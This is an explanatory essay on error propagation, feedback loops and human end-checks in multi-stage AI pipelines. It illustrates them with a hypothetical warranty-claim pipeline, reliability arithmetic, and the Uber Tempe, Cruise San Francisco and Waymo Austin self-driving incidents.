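# Feedback and Self-Checking in Multi-Stage AI Pipelines with a Human at the End

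## Pipelines, feedback loops and the person at the end

In a pipeline, the output of each stage is the input of the next. Many organisations now build AI systems this way. For example, one language model pulls facts out of a document, another writes something from those facts, a third checks the writing, and a person approves the result before it goes out. Some pipelines are much longer, such as the ten-stage one in *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026), which takes a medical question through literature search, screening, data extraction and statistics to a finished manuscript, with people making decisions at five points. Lin and Yeh have not yet tested whether its results are right.

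The builders of a multi-stage AI pipeline must decide what each stage passes on, where the checks go, and what happens to the mistakes that the person at the end finds. Engineers working on boilers, aircraft and chemical plants faced versions of these questions long before language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### A warranty claim in four stages

Suppose, for example, that a shop sells washing machines with a two-year warranty. In September 2026 a customer writes that her machine has broken down and attaches the receipt. An extractor model reads the email and the receipt and fills in a short record: product, fault, date of purchase. A drafter model turns the record into a letter that grants or refuses a free repair. A reviewer model compares the letter with the warranty policy. Then a clerk reads the letter and approves or rejects it.

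A handoff is a point where one stage passes its output, with any accompanying evidence, to the next. Here the pipeline passes on the record but not the receipt. The reviewer model acts as a gate, which is a check at a handoff that can stop an output, correct it or send it back. A gate that a person operates between stages is a human checkpoint. The clerk makes an end check, which looks only at the finished output, and she is the final reviewer because she approves or rejects it. A return channel is a path by which a correction, an answer or an outcome gets back to an earlier stage.

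Now suppose the receipt is dated 05/11/2024, meaning 5 November, but the extractor reads the month first and records 11 May 2024. The warranty still has weeks to run, but by the recorded date it ended in May, so the drafter produces a courteous refusal. The reviewer model finds no conflict between the letter and the policy, because a machine bought in May 2024 is out of warranty. The clerk sees a clear letter with a date and a rule that fits it. Every stage after the first did its job correctly. Three weeks later the customer complains, somebody checks the receipt, and the shop apologises. Unless somebody also changes the extractor, it will misread the next receipt in the same way.

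Handoffs that carry only one message, leaving behind material such as the receipt, are common and can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave maths problems to multi-stage pipelines in which only the first stage saw the problem, then reran them with the original problem shown to every stage. In the worst case, a four-stage pipeline running the open-weight model gemma-3-12B, accuracy was 15.0% when only the first stage saw the problem and 55.5% when every stage did. Much of the loss came from instructions that told a stage to reduce the problem to a list of quantities. In a three-stage version, telling that stage to also keep "every relationship stated between them" cut the same model's accuracy loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0. The team tested only maths, on models of at most 24 billion parameters, so the size of the loss may not carry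 over to letters and receipts. The mechanism should still apply, since a later stage can only work from what an earlier stage wrote down.

### Open loops and closed loops

A central-heating boiler on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, however warm or cold the house is. This is open-loop control, in which the controller acts without measuring the results. A thermostat uses closed-loop control, which adjusts to measured results. It compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the boiler on or off accordingly. If somebody leaves a window open, the thermostat keeps the boiler running longer.

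Despite its checks, the warranty pipeline is mostly open-loop. A gate that sends a bad draft back for rewriting closes a small loop within one claim, but nothing that happens after a letter goes out changes how the extractor handles the next receipt. Closing that larger loop requires a return channel that carries outcomes back to the pipeline.

The idea that safety depends on loops like these owes much to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the system lacked adequate constraints on how its parts behave together. The usual account treats an accident as a chain of events, such as a part breaking or an operator slipping, so prevention means sturdier parts and more barriers. Leveson argued that this account fits badly when every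 part works as specified. One of her cases is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the descent engines too soon, although every component met its requirements. The warranty letter went wrong in the same way on a smaller scale. Leveson's hazard-analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), grew out of her view of accidents and looks for hazards in control actions and the feedback they depend on.

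The control view is a way of asking questions, and its usefulness has to be shown case by case. It works less well for text than for boilers because a thermometer measures temperature directly, but we have no instrument that measures whether a letter is correct.

### What a controller needs, and what a final reviewer gets

Leveson takes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby four things that any controller must have: a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state the system is in. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing on safety management, list nearly the same four as a preference function, controllability, a system model and observability. A thermostat meets these conditions easily, with a setting of 20 degrees, a switch on the boiler, a model of one or two variables, and a thermometer.

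The model condition concerns the process model, which is the representation a controller, human or machine, has of the state of the thing it controls. In a person it is a mental picture, and in software it may be a few variables. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* traces many accidents to a process model that no longer matched the facts. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring with the car-deck doors open, believing they were shut.

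The clerk's goal is to send correct letters, though she probably also has a queue to clear. Her power to act is partial because she can reject a letter or retype a date but normally cannot change the extractor, so she can only act on one letter at a time.

Leveson says that all supervisors of automation need two models, one of the process and one of the machine that runs it, which is why the clerk's process model has gaps. She may know the warranty policy thoroughly without knowing that the extractor makes mistakes with dates. If she knew, she would open the receipt.

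Feedback is the condition the clerk meets least. *Engineering a Safer World* repeats a basic principle of system theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The clerk's measuring channel is the letter, which the pipeline itself produced. A note saying that the reviewer model passed the letter gives her less information than it seems to. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators received a signal that a valve had moved as commanded when it had not, because the signal was wired to show that power had reached the valve. Similarly, a "passed" label shows that the gate ran but gives no information about the date on the receipt.

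Asking a person to watch for problems does not fill this gap. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) re-examines the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, which happened as operators restarted a reactor after maintenance. On her reading, management seemed to rely on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the information or training to do it. The operators expected alarms during a start-up and took them for normal. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and added heat. Leveson asks what the operators could have known, rather than attributing the explosion to operator error. The stakes and pace differ in an office, but a reviewer who is given a finished document and told to catch anything odd is in much the same position.

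A shop can change these conditions. It can put the receipt next to the letter, tell the clerk which fields the extractor gets wrong, and give her a button that reports a bad date to the people who maintain the extractor. Each change addresses a particular condition.

### When the feedback comes too late

A thermostat whose thermometer runs an hour behind controls a house poorly, even if every instrument is accurate. If the room reaches its target of 20 degrees at noon, the thermometer doesn't show it until one o'clock, and the boiler overheats the house for that hour. When the room cools, the boiler comes on an hour late. Leveson separates the sources of such lags: a command may take time to act, the process may respond slowly, and the sensors may report only now and then. All of them limit how far and how quickly a controller can undo a disturbance.

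The shop's lag is three weeks, so if it sends forty letters a day, 840 have gone out before the first complaint about a misread date arrives. The complaint may come too late to help that customer, who may already have bought another machine. It can still help with later claims if somebody traces it back to the extractor and the shop has not replaced the model in the meantime. Customers who believed the refusal never write, so the shop doesn't hear about some errors, and those may be the most convincing ones.

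Information can also exist in an organisation without reaching the controller who needs it. The Moerdijk designers believed that the catalyst could not react with the chemical used to warm the reactor. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed, and the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. Leveson asks whether that knowledge entered the company's safety records and whether anybody at Moerdijk looked for it.

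*Engineering a Safer World* notes that when delays are long, a controller may need an open-loop or feedforward strategy, acting on a prediction before the result is in. In a pipeline, this means checking before the step that can't be undone. For the shop, that step is sending the letter.

### The arithmetic of ten stages

This is a reason to check before the letter goes out, but it leaves open whether to check after every stage or once at the end. Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, each stage gets its part right 95% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or 0.599, so about four outputs in ten contain at least one error.

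If a gate after every stage catches and repairs 80% of that stage's errors, each stage is right 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99 of the time, and the ten-stage chain is right 0.99^10 = 0.904 of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the same 90.4% for ten steps at 99% each, and 36.6% for a hundred. With no gates and one end check that catches and repairs 80% of bad outputs, the chain is right 0.599 + 0.401 × 0.8 = 0.920 of the time.

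| Arrangement | Calculation | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.95^10 | 60% |
| Gate after each stage, repairs 80% of errors | 0.99^10 | 90% |
| End check, repairs 80% of bad outputs | 0.599 + 0.401 × 0.8 | 92% |
| End check, repairs 50% of bad outputs | 0.599 + 0.401 × 0.5 | 80% |

One check at the end leaves more outputs correct than ten along the way, assuming that it corrects all of an output's errors at once. Out of 100 outputs, about 32 contain exactly one error and about 9 contain two or more. Both arrangements correct 80% of the outputs with one error. When there are two errors, the gates catch both 64% of the time, while the end check still corrects the output 80% of the time. If the end check instead had a separate 80% chance of finding each error, both arrangements would leave 90.4% of outputs correct.

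Early gates work better than an end check only if errors become harder to see or repair as they move downstream. An end check must catch and repair about 76% of bad outputs to match the ten gates, and at 50% it does much worse.

In the warranty case the decline is steep. A gate at the first handoff can easily detect the wrong date because it has the receipt, which the clerk doesn't have. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) simulates the same situation with a five-step pipeline that first decides which customer a record belongs to, then fetches a profile, scores a risk, applies rules and formats the answer. When the first step is unreliable, the other four still run with an average confidence of 0.875, and a check on any one of them would pass, although only 41% of the results are correct. Because the inputs were chosen for the simulation, it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show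 how common it is. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) plants errors in a four-agent financial report to measure whether checkers can still detect them at each later stage.

Some errors are easier to catch at the end of a pipeline. A wrong unit may produce an absurd total, and a fault in code may show up only when the whole program runs. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the error at each step as the previous step's error multiplied by a factor, plus any new error. An early error shrinks if the factor is below one and can grow if it is above one. They offer this as an analytical sketch and did not measure the factors.

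A designer can also change how visible an error is without moving the check. When Bu and colleagues built pipelines with a single lossy handoff, showing the original problem to the stage just after the loss recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points of accuracy that gemma-3-12B could regain. Showing it to the stage before the loss slightly lowered accuracy. Their stages solved problems, whereas a reviewer would check solutions, but the result suggests giving the reviewer the original material before adding more checks.

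### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The table assumes that checks never refuse good work. Real ones do, and a check's refusal of a correct output is a false rejection. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, adds this to the sum. If a stage is right with probability p, its gate catches a share c of errors and repairs a share r of those, flags a share f of correct work, and spoils a share b of what it wrongly flags, then the stage with its gate is right with probability

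p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

If the gates above flag 5% of correct work and spoil one in five of the pieces they flag, each stage drops from 99% to about 98%, and the chain from 90% to 82%. Even if the gates spoil nothing, a flawless run would still meet at least one false rejection 40% of the time. How much that matters depends on the work each rejection causes. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), the most frequent mistake of the automatic checks was a false rejection by a scan for banned words. The team accepted this because each one required only a single resubmission with new wording. Ten false rejections would matter more if a person had to handle each one.

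The 80% was also generous. It stands for c times r, so it requires repairs that nearly always work and a low escape rate, the share of errors present that a check fails to catch. Dastidar measured both on a spreadsheet checker that his own company sells. The checker caught about 20% of the faulty tasks and fixed about three quarters of those, with no good work spoiled. With those rates, the ten-stage chain ends at 65%, barely better than with no gates. The figures rest on six rescued tasks out of 400 and one vendor's product, so they are a poor estimate for other gates, but they do show that the 80% needs to be measured before anyone relies on it. Checks may also miss the same errors as the stages they check, because, as Cai and colleagues point out, correlated agents may share the same error. A reviewer model that also reads the month first would pass the wrong date even with the receipt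 in view, and adding more gates like it would not help.

Lin and Yeh quote the 60% figure for their ten-stage pipeline but say that it "substantially overstates the problem", for three reasons. People correct errors at the decision points, many errors do not cause further errors (a study wrongly dropped at screening is only missing), and the statistical stages run ordinary code, which adds no language-model mistakes. These reasons are sensible, but Lin and Yeh have no data yet on how much difference they make, and a missing study can still change a conclusion.

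A pipeline's overall success rate also depends on whether its stages fail independently. If each of ten stages fails on 5% of cases, the share of cases with no error at any stage could be as high as 95%, if all the stages fail on the same cases, or as low as 50%, if no two ever do. Multiplying the stages' success rates, which assumes independence, gives about 60%, but the true figure is usually higher because hard cases tend to trouble more than one stage. In *GraphFlow* (2026), calls to outside services succeeded 97.08% of the time, which implies about 74% over ten calls. Real runs could do worse, since a shared outage affects several calls together, or better, since retries or people fix some failures. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calls the multiplication formula an "intuition pump".

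The 60% can also be too high for a reason that has little to do with independence. Builders tend to measure each stage alone, on clean inputs, and a stage may do worse inside the chain. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) compared the two in a small pilot. With a mix of cheap and expensive models, the accuracies of the separate steps predicted 77.5% end-to-end success, but the actual rate was 25.0%. With the strongest models throughout, the prediction was 43.1% and the result 27.8%. The pilot drew its baseline from 21 tasks and has a confound that the paper acknowledges, so the gap may well shrink in a larger test. Still, the 95% in the calculation ought to be measured with each stage running inside the pipeline, on the inputs it actually receives from the stage before.

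## Two self-driving car accidents: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

A self-driving car continually runs a pipeline in which one stage detects the objects around the car, a second labels them, a third predicts where they will go, and a fourth plans the car's movement. When a self-driving car hits somebody, investigators can often recover what each stage passed to the next, second by second.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Neither accident is a guide to how safe such cars are in 2026.

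The fullest record of the Tempe accident is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Uber supplied most of the data, including a replay of the sensor recordings. Investigators found that Uber's data agreed with data from the car's own Volvo modules where both had recorded the same movements.

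### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software was travelling north in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue at about 44 mph. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. The operator, who sat alone at the wheel, had been told to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Ahead of the car, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

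The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its predictions depended heavily on labels. It predicted an object's path from a goal, which came from the label, and the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already seen it). A vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but if the software kept labelling her as a pedestrian, it could predict from her speed that she would cross.

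Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the object's tracking history and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
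| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the label changed, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object with a single known position. One position gives no direction or speed, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software relied on the goal and predicted that she would travel along the lane in the same direction as the car. But at 3.9 seconds before the impact, she had just entered that lane and was walking across it. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

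The handoff between labelling and prediction lost her earlier positions, even though the sensors tracked her until the crash. This resembles the warranty pipeline, where the drafter received a record without the receipt. The handoff also seems to have lost the uncertainty in the labels. A label that changes several times in about a second is a sign that it is unreliable, and a cautious driver who couldn't tell what was in the next lane would slow down. The NTSB describes no step that slowed the car or warned the operator when the labels were unstable. It directly criticises the loss of her earlier positions, but treating the changing label as a missed warning is an inference from its timeline.

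A simple check at this handoff could have compared each new object with the one that had just disappeared from the same spot, and carried the old positions over if they matched. The software would then have recorded something moving sideways towards the car's lane. It might still not have predicted a crossing in time, because the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle would have favoured a path along the lane.

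### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right, around what it had labelled a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds it predicted that a bicycle was moving into the car's lane, and the plan no longer worked. The software then registered an emergency for the first time.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three quarters of the car's maximum on that road, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software was meant to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was meant to take over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake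 violently when there was no hazard.

A car that stops hard without cause can get hit from behind. False rejections do harm in any pipeline, and delaying a check's action is one way to reduce that harm. But the design relied on the operator to act during the delay, and the system did not alert her when the delay began.

After the one-second delay, the design allowed hard braking only if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and begin to slow gently, but it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Braking within those limits could no longer prevent this collision, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was going about 40 mph and roughly 12 feet from the pedestrian. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

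The delay probably mattered less than it appears to. Under Uber's limits, braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum (7 divided by 5), and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within those limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. That might have changed the pedestrian's injuries but would not have prevented the collision. The NTSB concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risks of testing on public roads. But the system had already lost more than four seconds to wrong predictions before the delay began.

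### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The car's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize if both systems sent brake commands.

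Volvo later simulated the accident with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady pace. It was also simulating its own product. The system's pedestrian function worked up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time.

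Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, independently repeated the accident on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down greatly before hitting it. The factory brakes are therefore the best-supported answer to what could have changed the outcome, although this evidence comes from a reconstruction.

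The Volvo system could have helped because it used its own radar and camera and did not depend on the labels from Uber's software. It was less advanced than Uber's system but not prone to the same mistake. A check that relies on the output of the previous stage tends to have many shared errors, which are errors that both the stage and its checker are prone to. The NTSB wrote that switching off the Volvo systems without replacing their full capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy".

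### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed low in the centre console. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported problems, but the tablet's records show no interaction.

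According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. The board found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Investigators found nothing that would have blocked her view. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away the operator could have seen the pedestrian, but the margin is large even allowing for that.

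Of the four conditions of control, the operator had a goal, a steering wheel and a clear view of the road, but she was not watching it. The board connected this with automation complacency, the tendency to pay too little attention to a system because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The board reviewed research that found people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare, so a more reliable system can make its human monitor less likely to notice a failure.

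The board named Uber's supervision as a contributing factor. Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to a single operator, after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. Uber said the change let it put more cars on the road. Supervisors could use the camera inside the car to check whether operators were paying attention, but they rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its rule against phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

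An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have reached the operator 1.2 seconds before the impact. She looked up about one second before the impact anyway and needed nearly all of that second to start steering, so she would have gained a few tenths of a second at most. The board calculated that full braking had to begin about two seconds before the impact for the car to stop in time. Volvo's warning, at 2.5 seconds, might have let a distracted operator reduce the speed of the impact but probably not avoid it. An alert when the label first began to switch, at 3.8 seconds, would have left more time, but it would also have sounded for every other object the software struggled to label, and operators who hear frequent false alarms learn to ignore them. The estimates for all three alerts are conjecture, though the timings are well documented.

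### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, and when the NTSB published its report eleven months later, Uber was limiting its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when it could only soften a collision. It also raised the limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ on how quickly braking could build up. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed of 25 mph, which suggests that the delay had been unnecessary at that speed but does not settle what would have happened at 45 mph. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on, which required Uber to change its radar frequencies and work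 with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command took priority.

Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a safety department. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time of the crash.

In Uber's own simulation of the accident, its September 2018 software labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her crossing, and began braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash. Uber had changed several things at once, including the labelling, so the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

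### San Francisco: a wrong label and a second movement

The main sources on the Cruise accident include no comparable federal report, and the evidence comes largely from investigators whom Cruise hired. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise's staff knew and what they told regulators, but it did not interview any regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report left out GM's internal discussions.

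At about 9:29 p.m. a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The Nissan threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. The car's sensors detected the first collision, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her, Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The safety engineer Philip Koopman disagrees with Exponent in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). He argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her, but that its programming could not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian.

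What happened after the disputed first few moments is clearer. Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and made an error about its own position. According to Fortune (2024), the software labelled the event a side collision. The car then started to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragged her about 20 feet, and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

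Pulling over is reasonable if a car has been hit on its side and nobody is in front of it. The manoeuvre followed sensibly from the label, just as the warranty refusal followed from the wrong date, and no later stage checked whether the label was right. Koopman adds that the software lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her, and began to pull over without retaining the fact that the car had just run over a presumed pedestrian. In Tempe the software kept changing the label and losing the history, while in San Francisco one wrong label was enough because the next manoeuvre's effects on the person under the car could not be undone.

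Koopman suggests that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This would have made stopping a safe default, the state a system holds until there is good reason to leave it. The drawback is that waiting cars can block the road. Cruise's cars had already drawn complaints for getting stranded in the street, and critics accused them of interfering with emergency vehicles, which may help explain why a company would want its cars to clear the road after a minor collision. The waiting rule would also need a trigger that did not depend on the faulty label. A rule that applied only to collisions labelled as frontal, or only when the software still registered a pedestrian, would not have held this car still. A rule that applied after any collision would have kept it stopped until a person had looked.

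### What the remote staff knew, and when

Cruise had a remote assistance team in Arizona that received the first report of any accident and monitored it. It is uncertain whether its members could have stopped the car. During Cruise's own review in October 2023, an employee interviewed members of the team. According to the employee's notes, one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

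The notes are second-hand and give no exact times. If they are accurate, at least one person had reason to suspect a serious injury almost at once, but the car was moving before anybody could intervene. If the car had waited for approval, that person would have had a chance to refuse permission to move. That supports Koopman's proposal, but we can't know whether the remote staff would have realised that the woman was still under the car.

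Information about the accident was then slow to reach people at Cruise. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood and how far the car had travelled after the impact. A supervisor or colleague told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures on the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. At 12:16 a.m. Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, not knowing that this was false. The full video from the car became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system sent no notification until 6:28 a.m., when it had processed the rest of the car's data.

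At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the accident, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues in the company's incident channel that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. He had worked this out from technical data held at the remote assistance centre. The centre had this evidence of the dragging while senior managers were still preparing to tell reporters that the Nissan was to blame, but nothing passed it on to the people describing the accident in public.

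By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's representatives had meant to disclose it by playing the full video and did not mention it aloud. A poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings. The firm found no proof of deliberate deception, but it had access only to Cruise's side of the conversations with regulators. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, saying that Cruise had failed to disclose the manoeuvre.

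Cruise halted its operations and a safety recall followed. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, laid off 24% of its staff and cancelled its expansion plans, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman also recommended keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still under development. Uber had such a driver in Tempe and a camera pointed at her, but its supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

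## A robotaxi asks a human and gets the wrong answer: Austin 2026

After the Cruise accident, Koopman suggested that a car should stay still until a person has looked. That makes the person's answer a safety control, and the answer can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a driverless taxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. It sent a question to a remote worker, got a wrong answer and drove past the bus while students were boarding. There was no crash.

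### The stop on East Oltorf Street

This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, released on 3 March 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and on a dry road, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and remain stopped.

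The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction on the undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who give driverless cars information or advice from a distance. A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, the sixth and last vehicle to pass the bus.

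### What the agent may have seen

The NTSB has not said whether the agent had live video or a still image, how clearly it showed the bus, how long the agent took to reply, or what the car's own software had detected. If the software had recognised the stop arms and the car asked only for confirmation, the reply overrode better evidence. If the software had found only a large vehicle that might be a school bus, the car had little evidence to weigh against the reply, and the problem began with the car's perception. The answers may have to wait for the final report, which had not appeared by mid-November 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation, which began in January, would likely take 12 to 14 months.

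Two explanations for the wrong answer look less likely than others. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a critical report on seven self-driving companies, asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. Four cars passed the bus before the agent replied, so a delay that short could hardly matter unless the agent was looking at an image from before the arms came out. Markey's office also asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence. Waymo requires its overseas agents to hold only a local licence, but this agent worked in Michigan, and the NTSB does not mention a licence.

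The agent probably knew little about the scene beforehand, because Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars and do not follow each trip. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. An agent's process model therefore consists largely of what the car sends in those few seconds. If the agent saw other cars driving past the bus, the agent may have inferred that the bus's signals were off, though the NTSB does not make this connection. Nobody outside Waymo can judge whether the agent was overworked, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their agents intervene.

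### A yes-or-no question

The prompt asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent who couldn't see any signals might also have answered "No", particularly if the screen had no option for "I can't tell". The NTSB does not list the available replies. The car received only the "No", without the agent's reason.

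The wording also made the more dangerous mistake the easier one to make. An agent who overlooked the flashing lights would answer "No", which released the car. If the prompt had instead asked "Can you see that the stop arms are folded and the red lights are off?", an agent who had a poor view and answered "No" would have kept the car where it was, though one who overlooked the lights might still have wrongly answered "Yes". Asking about the arms and the lights separately, with a "can't tell" option for each, would be safer still but would take a few more seconds.

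Staying stopped at a school bus is the safe default, but in Austin a Waymo car drove on after one remote assistant gave a wrong one-word answer. Waymo told Markey's office that its driving system "can also reject RA suggestions if it deems it appropriate", where RA means remote assistance, but the system accepted this one. The NTSB does not mention any check of the answer against the car's sensors, so the software may have made no such check or made one that failed. Markey's office says the event casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The event shows that this protection can fail, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

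### Evidence for staying and evidence for going

One remedy is to let a single reply keep a car stopped but require more evidence to release it. The argument is that staying behind a bus whose signals are off wastes some time, while driving past one whose signals are on could kill a child.

Let p be the probability that the signals are active, H the harm expected from passing a bus in that state, and D the cost of waiting for no reason. Moving off makes sense only if pH is smaller than (1 − p)D, which means that

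p < D / (D + H).

If passing is a thousand times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when p is below about 0.1%.

A single reply may fall well short of that. Suppose that an agent answers wrongly 2% of the time, whether the signals are on or off, and that the software estimates a 90% chance that they are on before it asks. The odds are then 9 to 1, and a "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, which leaves a 16% chance that the signals are on. The 2% and 90% are invented, since Waymo has published neither its agents' error rate nor the software's estimate in Austin.

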